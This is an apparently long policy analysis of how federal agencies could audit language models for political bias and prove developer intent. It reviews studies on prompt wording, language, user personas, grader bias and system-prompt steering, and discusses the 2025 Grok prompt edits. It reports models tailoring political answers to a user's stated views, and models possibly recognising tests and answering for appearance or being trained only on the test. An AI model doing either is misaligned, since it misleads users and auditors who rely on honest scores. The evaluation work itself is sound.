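An agency could write a measurable standard into a contract and still learn little from the score, because its staff use the model under different conditions from those of the test. Psychologists judge tests by their reliability and validity. *Test-retest reliability* means that repeating the test gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. *Construct validity* means that the test measures what it is supposed to measure. A driving theory exam could be reliable, giving each candidate the same mark both times, without being a valid test of who drives safely.

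Political tests of language models are fairly reliable in the narrow sense that an identical prompt tends to get an identical answer. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked six models the same 500 highly partisan Pew questions four times, the models mostly chose the same option each time. But an agency's staff will hardly ever type the prompts used in a test.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* compared eight models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their choices in Swiss referendums. The models furthest to the left on the questionnaire should have sided most with the left in the referendums if both measured a model's general political position. The paper found no such pattern (the correlation was −0.25, which could easily be chance), though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate link. On the questionnaire, the models agreed with the Social Democrats 4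 points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte, but in the referendums they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more. A buyer who had seen only the questionnaire would therefore have expected the wrong result. Part of the change comes from the number of permitted answers, which was four on the questionnaire and two in the referendums.

### Forced choices and free answers

Much of the early research used the Political Compass Test, which allows four answers to each statement, none of them neutral. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given the test to language models and found that ten had pushed the models to pick an answer. When they tested ten models without that instruction, five gave at most one valid answer, and even the model that chose most often did so only about three quarters of the time. In a sample of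 100 answers without a valid choice, 63 gave arguments for both sides. A forced score therefore reflects choices that the model would often not have made otherwise.

The wording of the prompt also affected scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion of each statement, rather than how it "perceives" the statement, its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4, on scales from −10 to 10. This shift was larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart for 2020. Across ten rewordings, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

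These models are obsolete, and newer ones are steadier, though not all of them. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues swapped politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrants" for "undocumented migrants", without otherwise changing the question. The swap reversed which side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of question pairs for seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2 per cent for three closed ones. The closed models differed widely on multiple-choice questions, where GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in less than 1 per cent.

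The open-weight models changed sides more often on multiple-choice questions (24.0 per cent) than in free text (9.8 per cent). Their scores in the two formats correlated at 0.58, and in about three cases out of ten the two scores were not on the same side of the scale. An auditor who used multiple choice to save money could therefore reach a different verdict from one who used free text.

A model may score near the centre because it is barely responding to the questions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gave the Political Compass Test to eight open-weight models in 300 set-ups, varying the wording, the order of the options, the language and other features. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre. Only half of its answers leaned in the libertarian-left direction expected from earlier studies, the same share it would have got by picking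 at random. An auditor who rewarded closeness to the centre would have passed this model. Auditors can catch such a model by also asking about the opposite of each statement, since a model that responds to the content should change its answer.

*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, however, cites research in which the choice of model explained over 90 per cent of the variation in scores and the phrasing less than 2 per cent. Both findings can be true, because wording can move each score by a point or two while scores across a wide field of models differ by much more. The small share due to phrasing is reassuring for a researcher who wants to rank very different models, but it doesn't help an agency much, because a contract compares one model with a fixed pass mark.

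Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires, so it counts most heavily against median-voter matching. A party balance test compares two free-text answers from the same model, so a change that affects both equally cancels out.

### English, Spanish and French

The language of a test can also change a model's score. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave the Political Compass Test to five models in three languages (*Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). They used the official version in each language, sent each statement separately and repeated the whole test four times. The economic scores, on which lower numbers are further left, were as follows.

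| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7 | −3.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7 | −5.7 | −6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7 | −5.8 | −7.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.3 | −6.3 | −6.0 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9 | −6.6 | −6.2 |

All five models were on the economic left in every language, but their order changed. In four or five of the ten possible pairs, depending on the language and the axis, the model that was further left (or more libertarian) in English was no longer so in Spanish or French. On the economic axis in Spanish, all four reversals involve Mistral Large, which moved from the least left-wing model in English to the most left-wing in Spanish. Some of the other reversals mean little because the models were nearly tied in English.

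To check whether the differences came from the official translations, Levy Yeyati and colleagues had a translation program produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of questions, 12 persisted. The exception was Mistral Large's move to the left in Spanish, which shrank from 1.7 points to 1.2 and now depended on which questions they included. Rewording the questionnaires changed the results more. GPT-3.5's 2.1-point move to the right in Spanish disappeared. A different political questionnaire also produced differences between languages, but not always in the same models or directions. An auditor therefore can't test a model only in English and correct the score for Spanish.

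Levy Yeyati and colleagues also cite a study that found almost no overall difference between five Western European languages. The study covered only six models, all of which had first passed checks for consistent answers. This suggests that models that are consistent within one language may also be consistent across languages, but this would need testing before anyone relied on it. Models varied widely in the Swiss referendum study, where consistency across the country's four national languages ranged from 50 per cent for Mistral's model to 98 per cent for GPT-5.4.

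A model's origin is also a poor guide to how it will behave. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) tested how four open-weight models built on the same base model responded to Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. The model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted those claims least when the researchers asked in Russian, and the model adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. An agency whose chatbot answers the public in Spanish should test it in Spanish and report that score separately.

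### The person who seems to be asking

Even in one language, a model may answer differently depending on who the user appears to be. Törnberg and Schimmel added one sentence before each of their 500 questions: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." In another condition, the sentence named a progressive Democrat. For the 30 most partisan questions, they also had the models predict which answer the asker wanted to hear.

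| Stated asker | Questions on which the answer was closer to Democrats' | Predictions that the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Across the six models, claiming to be a conservative Republican lowered the share of answers closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 28 to 62 percentage points. On the study's main measure, which compares the models' answers with the spread of answers in each party, the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. Part of that imbalance is a ceiling effect, because models that already answer like Democrats three quarters of the time have little room to move left.

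Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that political tests partly measure what a model infers about the auditor. When they had the models describe who was likely to be asking a question that came with no introduction, 94 per cent of the descriptions named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On this account, the models lean left in tests partly because they infer that the auditor leans left.

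A smaller experiment in the same study suggests that explanation is incomplete. Introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework made no difference. Introducing the asker as a retiree filling in a survey or as an ordinary American moved the answers to the right, but only by about 7 per cent as much as the conservative Republican did on the same questions. If the lean were mostly a response to a presumed researcher, replacing the researcher with a retiree should have removed much more of it. The lean under ordinary conditions therefore seems mostly real, as Törnberg and Schimmel accept, but it is easy to reverse.

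Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found the same kind of adaptation when they gave models short biographies of the user. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and as much as 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had only small effects, so the models were responding mainly to stated politics rather than demographic stereotypes.

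One score per model is therefore not enough for an audit. A model that agrees with both conservative and liberal users could still have a central average. The auditor should report separate scores for users who state each political leaning and for users who state none. The auditor should also keep its identity out of the prompts. When Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as a researcher at a progressive or conservative think tank, the answers shifted in the same lopsided way, though less.

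### Conversations, searches and system prompts

Real users usually reveal their politics in passing rather than in a formal statement, and then they argue. Joan Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, notes in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that the published tests by OpenAI and Anthropic use single questions. Timoneda instead ran 7,500 longer conversations with six AI systems. In each, a scripted user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question, pressed twice for a direct answer, and finally asked the system to guess the user's ideology.

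The systems behaved very differently on abortion. GPT took each user's side. Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude gave a position to 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and to almost nobody else, but it did not move towards their views. Grok moved towards conservatives' views but gave liberals centrist answers. It also adapted to the user on gun control, which the user had not mentioned before. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems did not adapt their positions to the user. As a control, the scripted users asked about pineapple on pizza, and every system agreed with the user's taste. The systems can evidently detect and follow a user's preferences, so their restraint on politics comes from how their developers trained or configured them.

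Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. On abortion, Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 moved only towards those of conservatives. According to Timoneda, the average position stayed flat, so an audit that compared average scores would have missed the change. Evidence on longer arguments is mixed. Timoneda cites research in which sustained argument produced two to three times as much agreement with the user as a direct question, whereas *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a study in which models under pressure kept their position on up to 95 per cent of topics.

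When a model uses web search, its answers also depend on what the search finds. *Polistemics* (2026) measured how well models answer questions about German and Dutch politics when the information supplied to them is good, vague, contradictory or missing. With good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94 to 99 per cent. When the information was missing, Qwen's score for the left-wing party Die Linke was 28 points below its score for the others. The gaps came mainly from how well the models conveyed uncertainty and kept to their sources, and very little from biased wording. A model might therefore treat large and small parties equally in a test without search, but unequally when it relies on web pages that contain much more about the large ones.

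An auditor who turns search off is testing a different product, but with search on, the results change with the news. A reasonable compromise is to give every model the same saved search results, then run a smaller test with live search.

Customers' system prompts can have the largest effect. On the Political Compass Test's economic scale, Debevc and colleagues measured Gemma 3 12B at −2.7 with no assigned role, −7.4 when told to answer as a Marxist, and +6.9 when told to answer as a believer in laissez-faire. Agencies are unlikely to assign roles this extreme, but the results suggest that a customer's instructions can outweigh whatever lean the developer left in the model.

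Instructing a model to be moderate may make its answers milder without much changing their political direction. When told to answer as a centrist, the larger Gemma 3 27B chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 21 per cent of economic questions, down from 61 per cent. The share of its answers that leaned left fell only from 71 to 64 per cent.

Testing every combination of these conditions would be expensive. Three wordings, two languages, three kinds of user and two system prompts make 36 versions of each request, so a test with Anthropic's 1,350 pairs would grow to 48,600. The auditor can instead assign one version at random to each pair, using the same version for both requests. The test then stays at 1,350 pairs, with about 675 in each language, which is enough to reveal a large difference between the two. Debevc and colleagues similarly sampled 300 set-ups instead of running them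 all.

### Bias in the grader

A grader's own political leanings can also change an essay's score. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three AI graders that had shown different leanings in earlier tests, and checked them on three control answers. On a scale where positive means left and negative means right, the left-wing answer averaged 50, the right-wing answer −62 and the balanced answer 15.5. If the balanced answer really was balanced, an auditor who treated zero as neutral would have called it left-leaning. The three graders agreed closely, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. An auditor should have people from both parties approve several balanced answers, and use the grader's scores for those as the neutral point.

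Human graders' political loyalties can affect their scores. In *EVINCE* (2024), annotators rated news reports on political scandals. Democratic-leaning annotators saw more negativity than Republican-leaning annotators in reports on Democratic scandals, and less in reports on Republican scandals. The gap was about one step on the scale, such as from "neutral" to "weak negative".

Giving an AI grader a political identity can have a similar effect. Debevc and colleagues had models judge whether texts were hate speech while playing assigned political roles. The assigned ideology, the wording of the role and the surrounding context each typically shifted the model's estimated probability of hate speech by 0.02 to 0.14. These effects are modest, and judging hate speech is a different task from judging neutrality. Shifts of this size would matter most in borderline cases. In Anthropic's test, where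 the cut-off is a probability of 0.5, a drop of 0.1 would change the verdict on any pair at 0.55.

A grader made by the company under test may favour that company's model. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* offers some evidence, because Grok wrote one of the encyclopedias and was also one of the four graders. All four rated Grokipedia as more biased than Wikipedia. On a scale from 0 to 2, the gap was 0.24 points for Claude, 0.09 for Mistral, 0.08 for DeepSeek and 0.04 for Grok. Grok may have been lenient towards its own writing, or it may be worse at telling the two encyclopedias apart. A larger problem was that the graders differed in strictness. All four gave the same rating to only 24 per cent of the articles, although 88 per cent of the ratings were within one step of each other.

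*Poli-Bias* took reasonable precautions with its AI grader. The researchers chose Claude because they were testing no other Anthropic model, and they required it to support each score with quotations. They also had a second model from another company regrade everything, hid the names of the countries in the answers, and had two people grade 50 pairs without seeing the AI's scores. The ranking of the models held up, and hiding the names changed little. An auditor of party balance could copy most of these precautions. Hiding the party would be hard, though, because a grader can tell which side an essay in favour of a tax cut is on even if it doesn't mention the Republicans.

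The choice of grader affects pass rates more than averages. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used any one of their three AI graders instead of the full panel, the measured effects of political wording changed by only 0.09 points on average. But the share of free-text answers in which the open-weight models changed sides varied from 7.8 to 20.5 per cent, depending on the grader. A small disagreement between graders can move an answer across the cut-offs that contracts depend on. The rating scale is another choice to fix in advance. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) examines how AI graders' scores depend on the numerical scale they use, with political leaning as one of its tasks.

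### Training to the test

So far, nobody has been trying to defeat the test, so a high score is informative. A developer who hasn't trained for the test can earn one only if its model gives fairly neutral answers. But Goodhart's law, as Timoneda quotes it, holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Once a score decides who wins a contract, vendors will train for the test and look for the easiest way to raise their scores, which may have little to do with neutrality.

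A score can be too high even if the vendor is honest. Suppose a vendor trains 20 equally neutral versions of a model, and luck typically moves each version's score up or down by about 0.6 points. If the vendor submits the highest-scoring version, the submitted score will be about 1.1 points too high on average.

Vendors can also train directly on a measure of slant. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) does this openly, to make models more balanced. An AI grader compares each answer with one left-wing and one right-wing example and places it on a scale from 1 (strongly left) to 5 (strongly right), with 3 as balanced. The researchers added a separate score for helpfulness to stop the model from earning good marks with shallow or fence-sitting answers, which they evidently expected it to learn if trained on slant alone. They also warn in the grading instructions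 that the two examples often contain hidden bias, in which case the midpoint between them might not be neutral.

Training of this kind isn't cheating in itself. If a vendor trains a model on thousands of varied requests and it also becomes more even-handed on requests outside its training data, the agency has got what it wanted. The training is a problem when the model improves only on the test. For example, a model might learn to write balanced essays on the 150 topics in a public benchmark and remain as slanted as before on other topics.

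A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The models in Törnberg and Schimmel's study could often detect from the format that a researcher was asking. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, suggests that explicit wording lets models recognise what a question is meant to measure and give a socially desirable answer. The paper proposes this as an explanation for conflicting results on question formats but does not demonstrate it.

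There is little direct evidence that signs of a test have a large effect on political scores. When Debevc and colleagues reminded their models that they were taking a political test, most results moved only slightly towards the centre. Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the asker as an AI audit researcher and found changes of no more than five points, in no consistent direction. But their models mostly assumed a researcher was asking anyway, so the introduction may have added no information. A better check would compare a model's slant when the same political content appears in an obvious questionnaire and in ordinary office tasks, such as summarising a constituent's letter.

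### Hidden questions, new questions and real use

The simplest defence against training to the test is to keep the questions secret. The vendor can still train for neutrality in general, but not for particular items. However, secrecy prevents outsiders from judging whether the paired requests match, which anyone can do with Anthropic's public set. An auditor can recover some of that trust by letting reviewers from both parties inspect the questions in confidence. Publishing a digital fingerprint of the file before the test would also let people confirm that nobody changed the questions after seeing the results. The contract would determine how much of the method the vendor may see.

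Keeping the test questions secret is also hard. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives every question the first time the auditor uses it. The agency could avoid this by running the model on servers it controls, if the vendor permits it.

Rotation gives up less transparency. An auditor with 1,200 hidden pairs could retire and publish 300 of them every three months and write 300 new ones. The whole set would turn over within a year, and critics could eventually examine every question, though only after it had been used in scoring. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model's score falls from 96 to 93 per cent, the model may have got worse or the new questions may be harder. To find out, the auditor can run an unchanged model on both the old and the new questions. An open-weight model suits this best, because a company can withdraw or alter a hosted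 model but can't change a copy the auditor has downloaded.

Samples of real use, drawn from an agency's own records, contain the formats, languages, long conversations and system prompts that single-question tests leave out, and they lack an exam format that a model could recognise. However, they exist only after the agency has started using the product, so they can't inform the original purchase. They also don't come in matched pairs, so if a user asks for a summary of the case against a border wall, the auditor has to write the opposite request and run it under the same conditions. Transparency suffers most here, because messages to a benefits office are full of personal details and the auditor could publish little beyond totals.

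These methods work better together. An auditor could publish half of a test, so that everyone can see what it requires, and keep an equivalent half hidden. A much better score on the public half would suggest that the vendor had trained on it. The agency should then rely on the hidden score and, after the purchase, use records of real use to check whether that score was also too high.

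## Proving that a developer intended a bias

Even a score that holds up in real use shows only that a model has a political leaning. To prove a breach of the order's ban on judgments that developers "intentionally encode", an agency also needs evidence of the developer's intent.

### Several causes of one lean

In October 2026 the research group Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American congressional and governors' races, three times each, with web search on. The Taiwanese journalist 林承志 (2026) reported in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that when the models named a major-party candidate, GPT chose the Democrat about 97 per cent of the time and Grok chose the Republican about 92 per cent of the time.

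The evidence for these leans is very strong, but their causes are unclear. When the researchers turned search off and listed the candidates in the question, there were 441 races in which Grok declined all three times to choose a candidate, so its choices may have depended heavily on what it found online. Each Grok request also contained about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither read nor remove. Those tokens might contain a partisan instruction or only directions for using a tool.

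Suppose a model writes better essays for gun control than against it. The web may contain more good essays for gun control. The people who rated answers during training may have preferred them. A safety rule against helping people obtain weapons may have weakened the model's essays against gun control. Or the developer may have instructed the model to favour gun control. Only the last explanation clearly fits the words "intentionally encode". The developer also adopted the safety rule deliberately, but based it on a judgment about danger, and an agency would have to argue that this judgment was really ideological.

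Comparing a finished model with its pre-trained version can help show which stage of training produced a bias. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) found that 18 models preferred the Democratic nominee in a simulated presidential election, and that the preference was stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in their pre-trained versions. Part of the lean therefore came from post-training, the stage that developers control most closely. But raters' preferences and safety rules also affect the model at that stage, so the comparison doesn't prove that the developer intended the bias.

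A model can have a political bias its owner doesn't want. In *AI's Political Architecture*, readers rated Grok the most left-leaning model, although its owner, Elon Musk, had spent months complaining that it was too progressive.

### Knowing about a lean and leaving it in place

Intent is harder to judge when a developer measures a political lean in its model, doesn't correct it and sells the model anyway. American criminal law often distinguishes acting in order to cause a result from acting while knowing that it will follow. The order doesn't define "intentionally", so the word could cover only the first or both.

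The narrow reading fits the verb "encode" better, because encoding a judgment means putting it in, and a developer that only leaves an existing lean uncorrected hasn't done that. But developers keep training new versions. If a company discovers that its rating instructions produce a large gap between the parties and uses the same instructions for the next model, it is difficult to call the second gap an accident.

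If knowing about a bias counted as intending it, a vendor could protect itself by not testing for it. Anthropic, for example, publishes its own test results. If most of the prompt pairs that failed favoured one party, those results would be evidence against the company, while a competitor that had run no tests would be safe.

Knowledge of a bias is a poor test of intent by itself, though it can be part of one. A vendor that knew of a large lean and rejected an easy remedy because it liked the result would have acted intentionally on almost any reading. The contract can also make intent less important. Order 14319 gives vendors a reasonable period to correct noncompliance. Once an agency has notified a vendor of a gap larger than the contract allows, it can judge the vendor by whether it tries to fix the gap, which is much easier to establish than what its engineers wanted.

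### Records that could show intent

Evidence of intent is mostly in documents.

| Record | Entry that would suggest intent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | "Treat stricter border control as common sense" | Reveals nothing about training |
| Behaviour guidelines | A rule to use one party's terms for disputed policies | The model may not follow them |
| Instructions to raters | Higher marks for answers that call tax cuts unfair | Raters also apply their own preferences |
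| Training data choices | A filter that removes one side's magazines | The filter may have had another purpose, such as removing spam |
| Change log | An edit made to shift a political answer, with its author and approver | The stated reason may not be the real one |

A vendor can hand over all of these records without giving up its model's weights, which the order tells agencies to avoid demanding where practicable. The weights would do little to prove intent anyway, since they don't record why the developer made its choices. OMB's memorandum mentions system prompts and some training activities but not rater instructions or change logs. An agency could still request those, because the memorandum's list only gives examples. A reseller may have none of these records and would need the developer's cooperation to get them.

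Documents can also count in a developer's favour. Anthropic has published some of the character traits on which it trains Claude, including the aim that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal, and respect for "traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints". Including the second trait was a deliberate judgment about ideology, but it would be odd to call it partisan when it names both sides. An auditor should compare such published statements with the instructions that raters received, because a company could publish even-handed guidelines and still reward slanted answers.

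### The changes to Grok in 2025

Musk's company xAI changed Grok's instructions several times in 2025. The main changes could not have breached the order, because they came before it and affected a consumer chatbot on the social network X. But they show how well the available evidence would work in a dispute.

xAI dated one edit to the early hours of 14 May, according to The Decoder (2025), a technology news site. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus...* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that an employee's change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against its internal policies. xAI had also blamed its staff in February, when someone instructed Grok to censor criticism of Musk and Trump. The May edit had got round xAI's review process, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking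 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported. xAI promised stricter checks. It would also publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team, according to Kachwala (2025), in *Musk's xAI updates Grok chatbot after 'white genocide' comments*.

xAI's account comes close to describing intentional encoding. What it disputes is whose intention it was. If an employee's unauthorised act doesn't count as the developer's, a company with weak controls has a better defence than one with strict controls, which is a good reason to make vendors answer for anyone they allow to edit a prompt. Outsiders can't check the account in detail, because xAI never published the altered prompt.

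The changes that summer were company policy. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix, and by 6 July its prompt encouraged "politically incorrect" answers. The New York Times later tested Grok under the successive prompts, using 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers to the political right* summarises the results. Under the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but under the July prompt it associated the left with more violent incidents.

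By 11 July, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Its answers on social issues moved to the left, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"*. A business version that ran without the public prompt was much more neutral.

This kind of replay is better evidence than a comparison of old and new screenshots, because varying the prompt separates its effect from that of retraining. Musk's public remarks show the purpose. In another case, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern of Musk's, as Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) noted. An agency could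 hope for little more proof of intent than a complaint, a promise and a change in the promised direction.

Even so, xAI could argue that it was removing a bias. The Grok 4 prompt told the model to look for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" on controversial questions, an instruction that could appear in any neutrality policy. It then told the model to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. The two claims about violence don't strictly contradict each other, since one concerns deaths and the other incidents. Fortune (2025) reported in July that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes, and with what intentions. An agency could prove that xAI meant to change Grok's political answers, but it would still have to show that the new answers expressed a partisan judgment.

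An instruction can have effects that its author didn't want. After xAI's instructions encouraged politically incorrect answers, Grok praised Hitler. The company apologised and temporarily withdrew that wording. Musk, quoted by PolitiFact, said this happened because Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Grok 4's searches for Elon Musk's posts may have been the weakest evidence that xAI intended a bias, although they looked the most damning. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) reported that the programmer Simon Willison found in July 2025 that Grok 4 checked Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. But Willison suspected that nobody had told it to. Briefly's *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reported that the prompt contained no such instruction and that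 Grok may have inferred from Musk's ownership of xAI that his opinions were relevant.

### Whether publication is enough

The order exempts judgments "readily accessible to the end user", so a vendor might argue that publishing its prompt makes even a deliberate slant lawful. This argument works only for judgments that the prompt states, such as an instruction to "argue for lower taxes". Readers could not have predicted Grok's answers about political violence from a prompt that permitted it to be "politically incorrect".

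Where a developer publishes the document also matters, because few people who come across Grok on X will look for its instructions on GitHub. The Grok 4 prompt included an instruction not to mention the guidelines unless a user explicitly asked. Asking helps only users who already suspect something, and a model may describe its own prompt wrongly.

A constitution, a document in which a developer sets out the values and conduct it wants from a model, is further removed from any particular answer. It describes aims that the model may not meet, and it won't include a lean that came from a choice of training data. It also may not apply to the product in question. Anthropic lets customers who build on Claude configure it to reflect their own values, so users of an agency's chatbot could read everything Anthropic has published and still not know what instructions the contractor gave the chatbot.

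The best argument for accepting publication is that the order itself offers disclosure as a way to comply, and its drafters presumably meant that option to work. But they also wrote that the judgments must be readily accessible to the "end user". A short notice inside the product, with a link to the prompt actually in use, would fit both passages. An agency could test the notice by giving twenty employees two minutes with the chatbot to find out how it has been instructed to handle disputed topics. If most fail, the judgments aren't readily accessible.

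### Detecting steering from outside

Even when a vendor publishes nothing, an auditor can look for signs that the vendor has changed something. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett (2025) adapted other researchers' statistical test for whether two chatbots share a system prompt. The test needs only the model's answers.

1. Write several open questions related to a topic, such as how schools should teach history, and collect a batch of answers to each.
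2. Ask the same questions later and collect a second batch.
3. Use a separate program to convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and average the vectors in each batch.
4. Calculate the similarity of the two averages, a and b, as s = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|), which is 1 if they point in the same direction.
5. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches at random, recalculate the similarity, and repeat many times.

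If the model hasn't changed, the real batches should be about as similar as the shuffled ones. The test reports a change when

p = shuffles with similarity ≤ s ÷ all shuffles < 0.05

For example, if only 3 of 1,000 shuffles produce batches as dissimilar as the real ones, p is 0.003 and the auditor should investigate.

Kröger and Barkett simulated steering by adding beliefs to system prompts. In one experiment, the prompt gave the model a religious outlook. In another, it made the model sympathetic to a conspiracy theory or political controversy but told it not to mention this. The questions in that experiment were about general politics. The test's accuracy ranged from 95 to 100 per cent across GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For Grok 4, they rewrote xAI's published prompt to favour conservative Christian values, and the test was right in all 50 comparisons. Across all the experiments,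 it missed 10 of 454 changes and wrongly reported a change in 5 of the 196 comparisons where the prompt had stayed the same.

These results show that the test detects changes, but not that it detects ideology specifically. The control comparisons used identical prompts, and no experiment tried a harmless edit, such as giving the model an interest in gardening. The results therefore can't show whether the test reacted to the beliefs or just to the added personality. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge that even typing errors in a system prompt can trigger the test. The Grok result also comes from a single, fairly blatant rewrite, and none of the experiments covered fine-tuning or changes to training data.

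An auditor who checked 20 unchanged topics every week at this threshold would expect about one false alarm a week. The auditor would therefore need a stricter threshold or a repeat test before accusing anyone.

Such monitoring is manageable. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. The models' answers about which candidate was "competent" or "compassionate", among other traits, shifted over that period. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, the researchers didn't attribute the shifts to Kamala Harris's nomination alone, because many things could have caused them.

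The similarity score can show that a model's answers shifted, but not whether they moved left or right, or why. In May 2025, the test would probably have detected a change in Grok whether the edit came from a rogue employee, company policy or a botched update. That would have given an agency a date. If its contract had required the vendor to keep a change log, the agency could then have asked for that week's entries, including the old and new wording, the author, the reason and the approval. The test would not detect a lean that was present before the auditor collected the first batch of answers, so the agency would have to rely on training records to investigate it.

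## Who runs the audit and what follows a failure

M-26-04 allows federal agencies to request the training records that could show a developer's intent from a vendor, but does not require them to do so.

### The documents that agencies request

In every solicitation for an LLM, an agency must request four things:

- an acceptable use policy, in which the developer sets out appropriate and inappropriate uses;
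- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the benchmark scores;
- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides;
- a way for users to tell the vendor about outputs that violate the Unbiased AI Principles.

Large developers already publish most of this for their ordinary customers. A vendor could supply all four without having tested its model for political bias. Only the last item mentions the principles, and it is a way to collect complaints after the agency has bought the product.

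An agency can request more, for example if the public will use the chatbot. The optional list includes the system prompt's guidance for questions open to interpretation, the kinds of output that filters block, and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. It also includes the methods and results of the vendor's bias evaluations, such as tests with prompt pairs, and any filters or fine-tuning a reseller has added.

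None of these documents sets a passing score. If a vendor reports that its model favoured one party in 80 of 1,000 prompt pairs and the other party in 20, it has done what the agency asked, but the contracting officer must still decide whether the gap is acceptable. An officer elsewhere could decide differently about the same model. M-26-04 lets agencies use the disclosures to compare competing offers, which is easier than setting a threshold, but the comparison would mean little unless the vendors had run the same test.

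### Materiality

A contract requirement is material if it is important enough to affect whether the government buys or pays. M-26-04 advises agencies to label the relevant document requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that an agency can terminate a contract for default if the vendor "refuses to take corrective action". A low score is therefore not enough for termination unless the vendor also refuses to fix the problem. It is less clear what happens if the vendor tries to fix the problem and fails.

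The "material" label also applies to the documents rather than to neutrality. A vendor plainly breaks a material requirement if it withholds its model card, but it can meet that requirement with a card that reports poor results.

The law firm Baker Botts warned that the label could expose contractors to the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and a penalty for every non-compliant invoice. The risk is probably smaller than this suggests. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the government can't make a requirement material just by calling it a condition of payment. The Court also said that if an agency knows of a violation and still pays in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement is not material. A vendor would therefore be much safer if it reported a large partisan gap and the agency kept paying than if it hid the gap.

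### Agency practice so far

The clause attached to the Department of Energy's letter of May 2026 makes the principles themselves material. Under its own definition of neutrality, an AI system must not, by default, "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". This is easier to audit than the executive order's wording because it doesn't depend on the developer's intent. "Systematically" allows for random variation, and "default" allows for one-sided texts that a user requests. "Viewpoint" is too broad, though. Read literally, the clause forbids a model to disfavour the view that vaccines cause autism, even though the truth-seeking principle requires the model to disfavour it.

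Contractors do most of the testing. They must run documented bias evaluations, with prompt pairs "where feasible", repeat their checks every year, and give the department summaries on request. The clause is unclear about who writes the tests, since it refers to "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The letter also directs contracting officers to set minimum thresholds for accuracy and performance, but for bias it requires only a plan for testing and mitigation.

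If the department finds a material failure, it can send the contractor written notice. The contractor must then carry out an acceptable correction plan within a specified period at its own expense. If it doesn't, the department may withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or terminate the contract. Graduated remedies are sensible because they let the department suspend a slanted speechwriting function while still using the same tool to summarise engineering reports.

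The Pentagon's October guidance lets the office that needs the product choose the transparency requirements. According to Harper, it also suggests that contracts define their key terms. That would fill a gap in the executive order, but a vendor may have to meet several definitions of "neutral" if each office writes its own.

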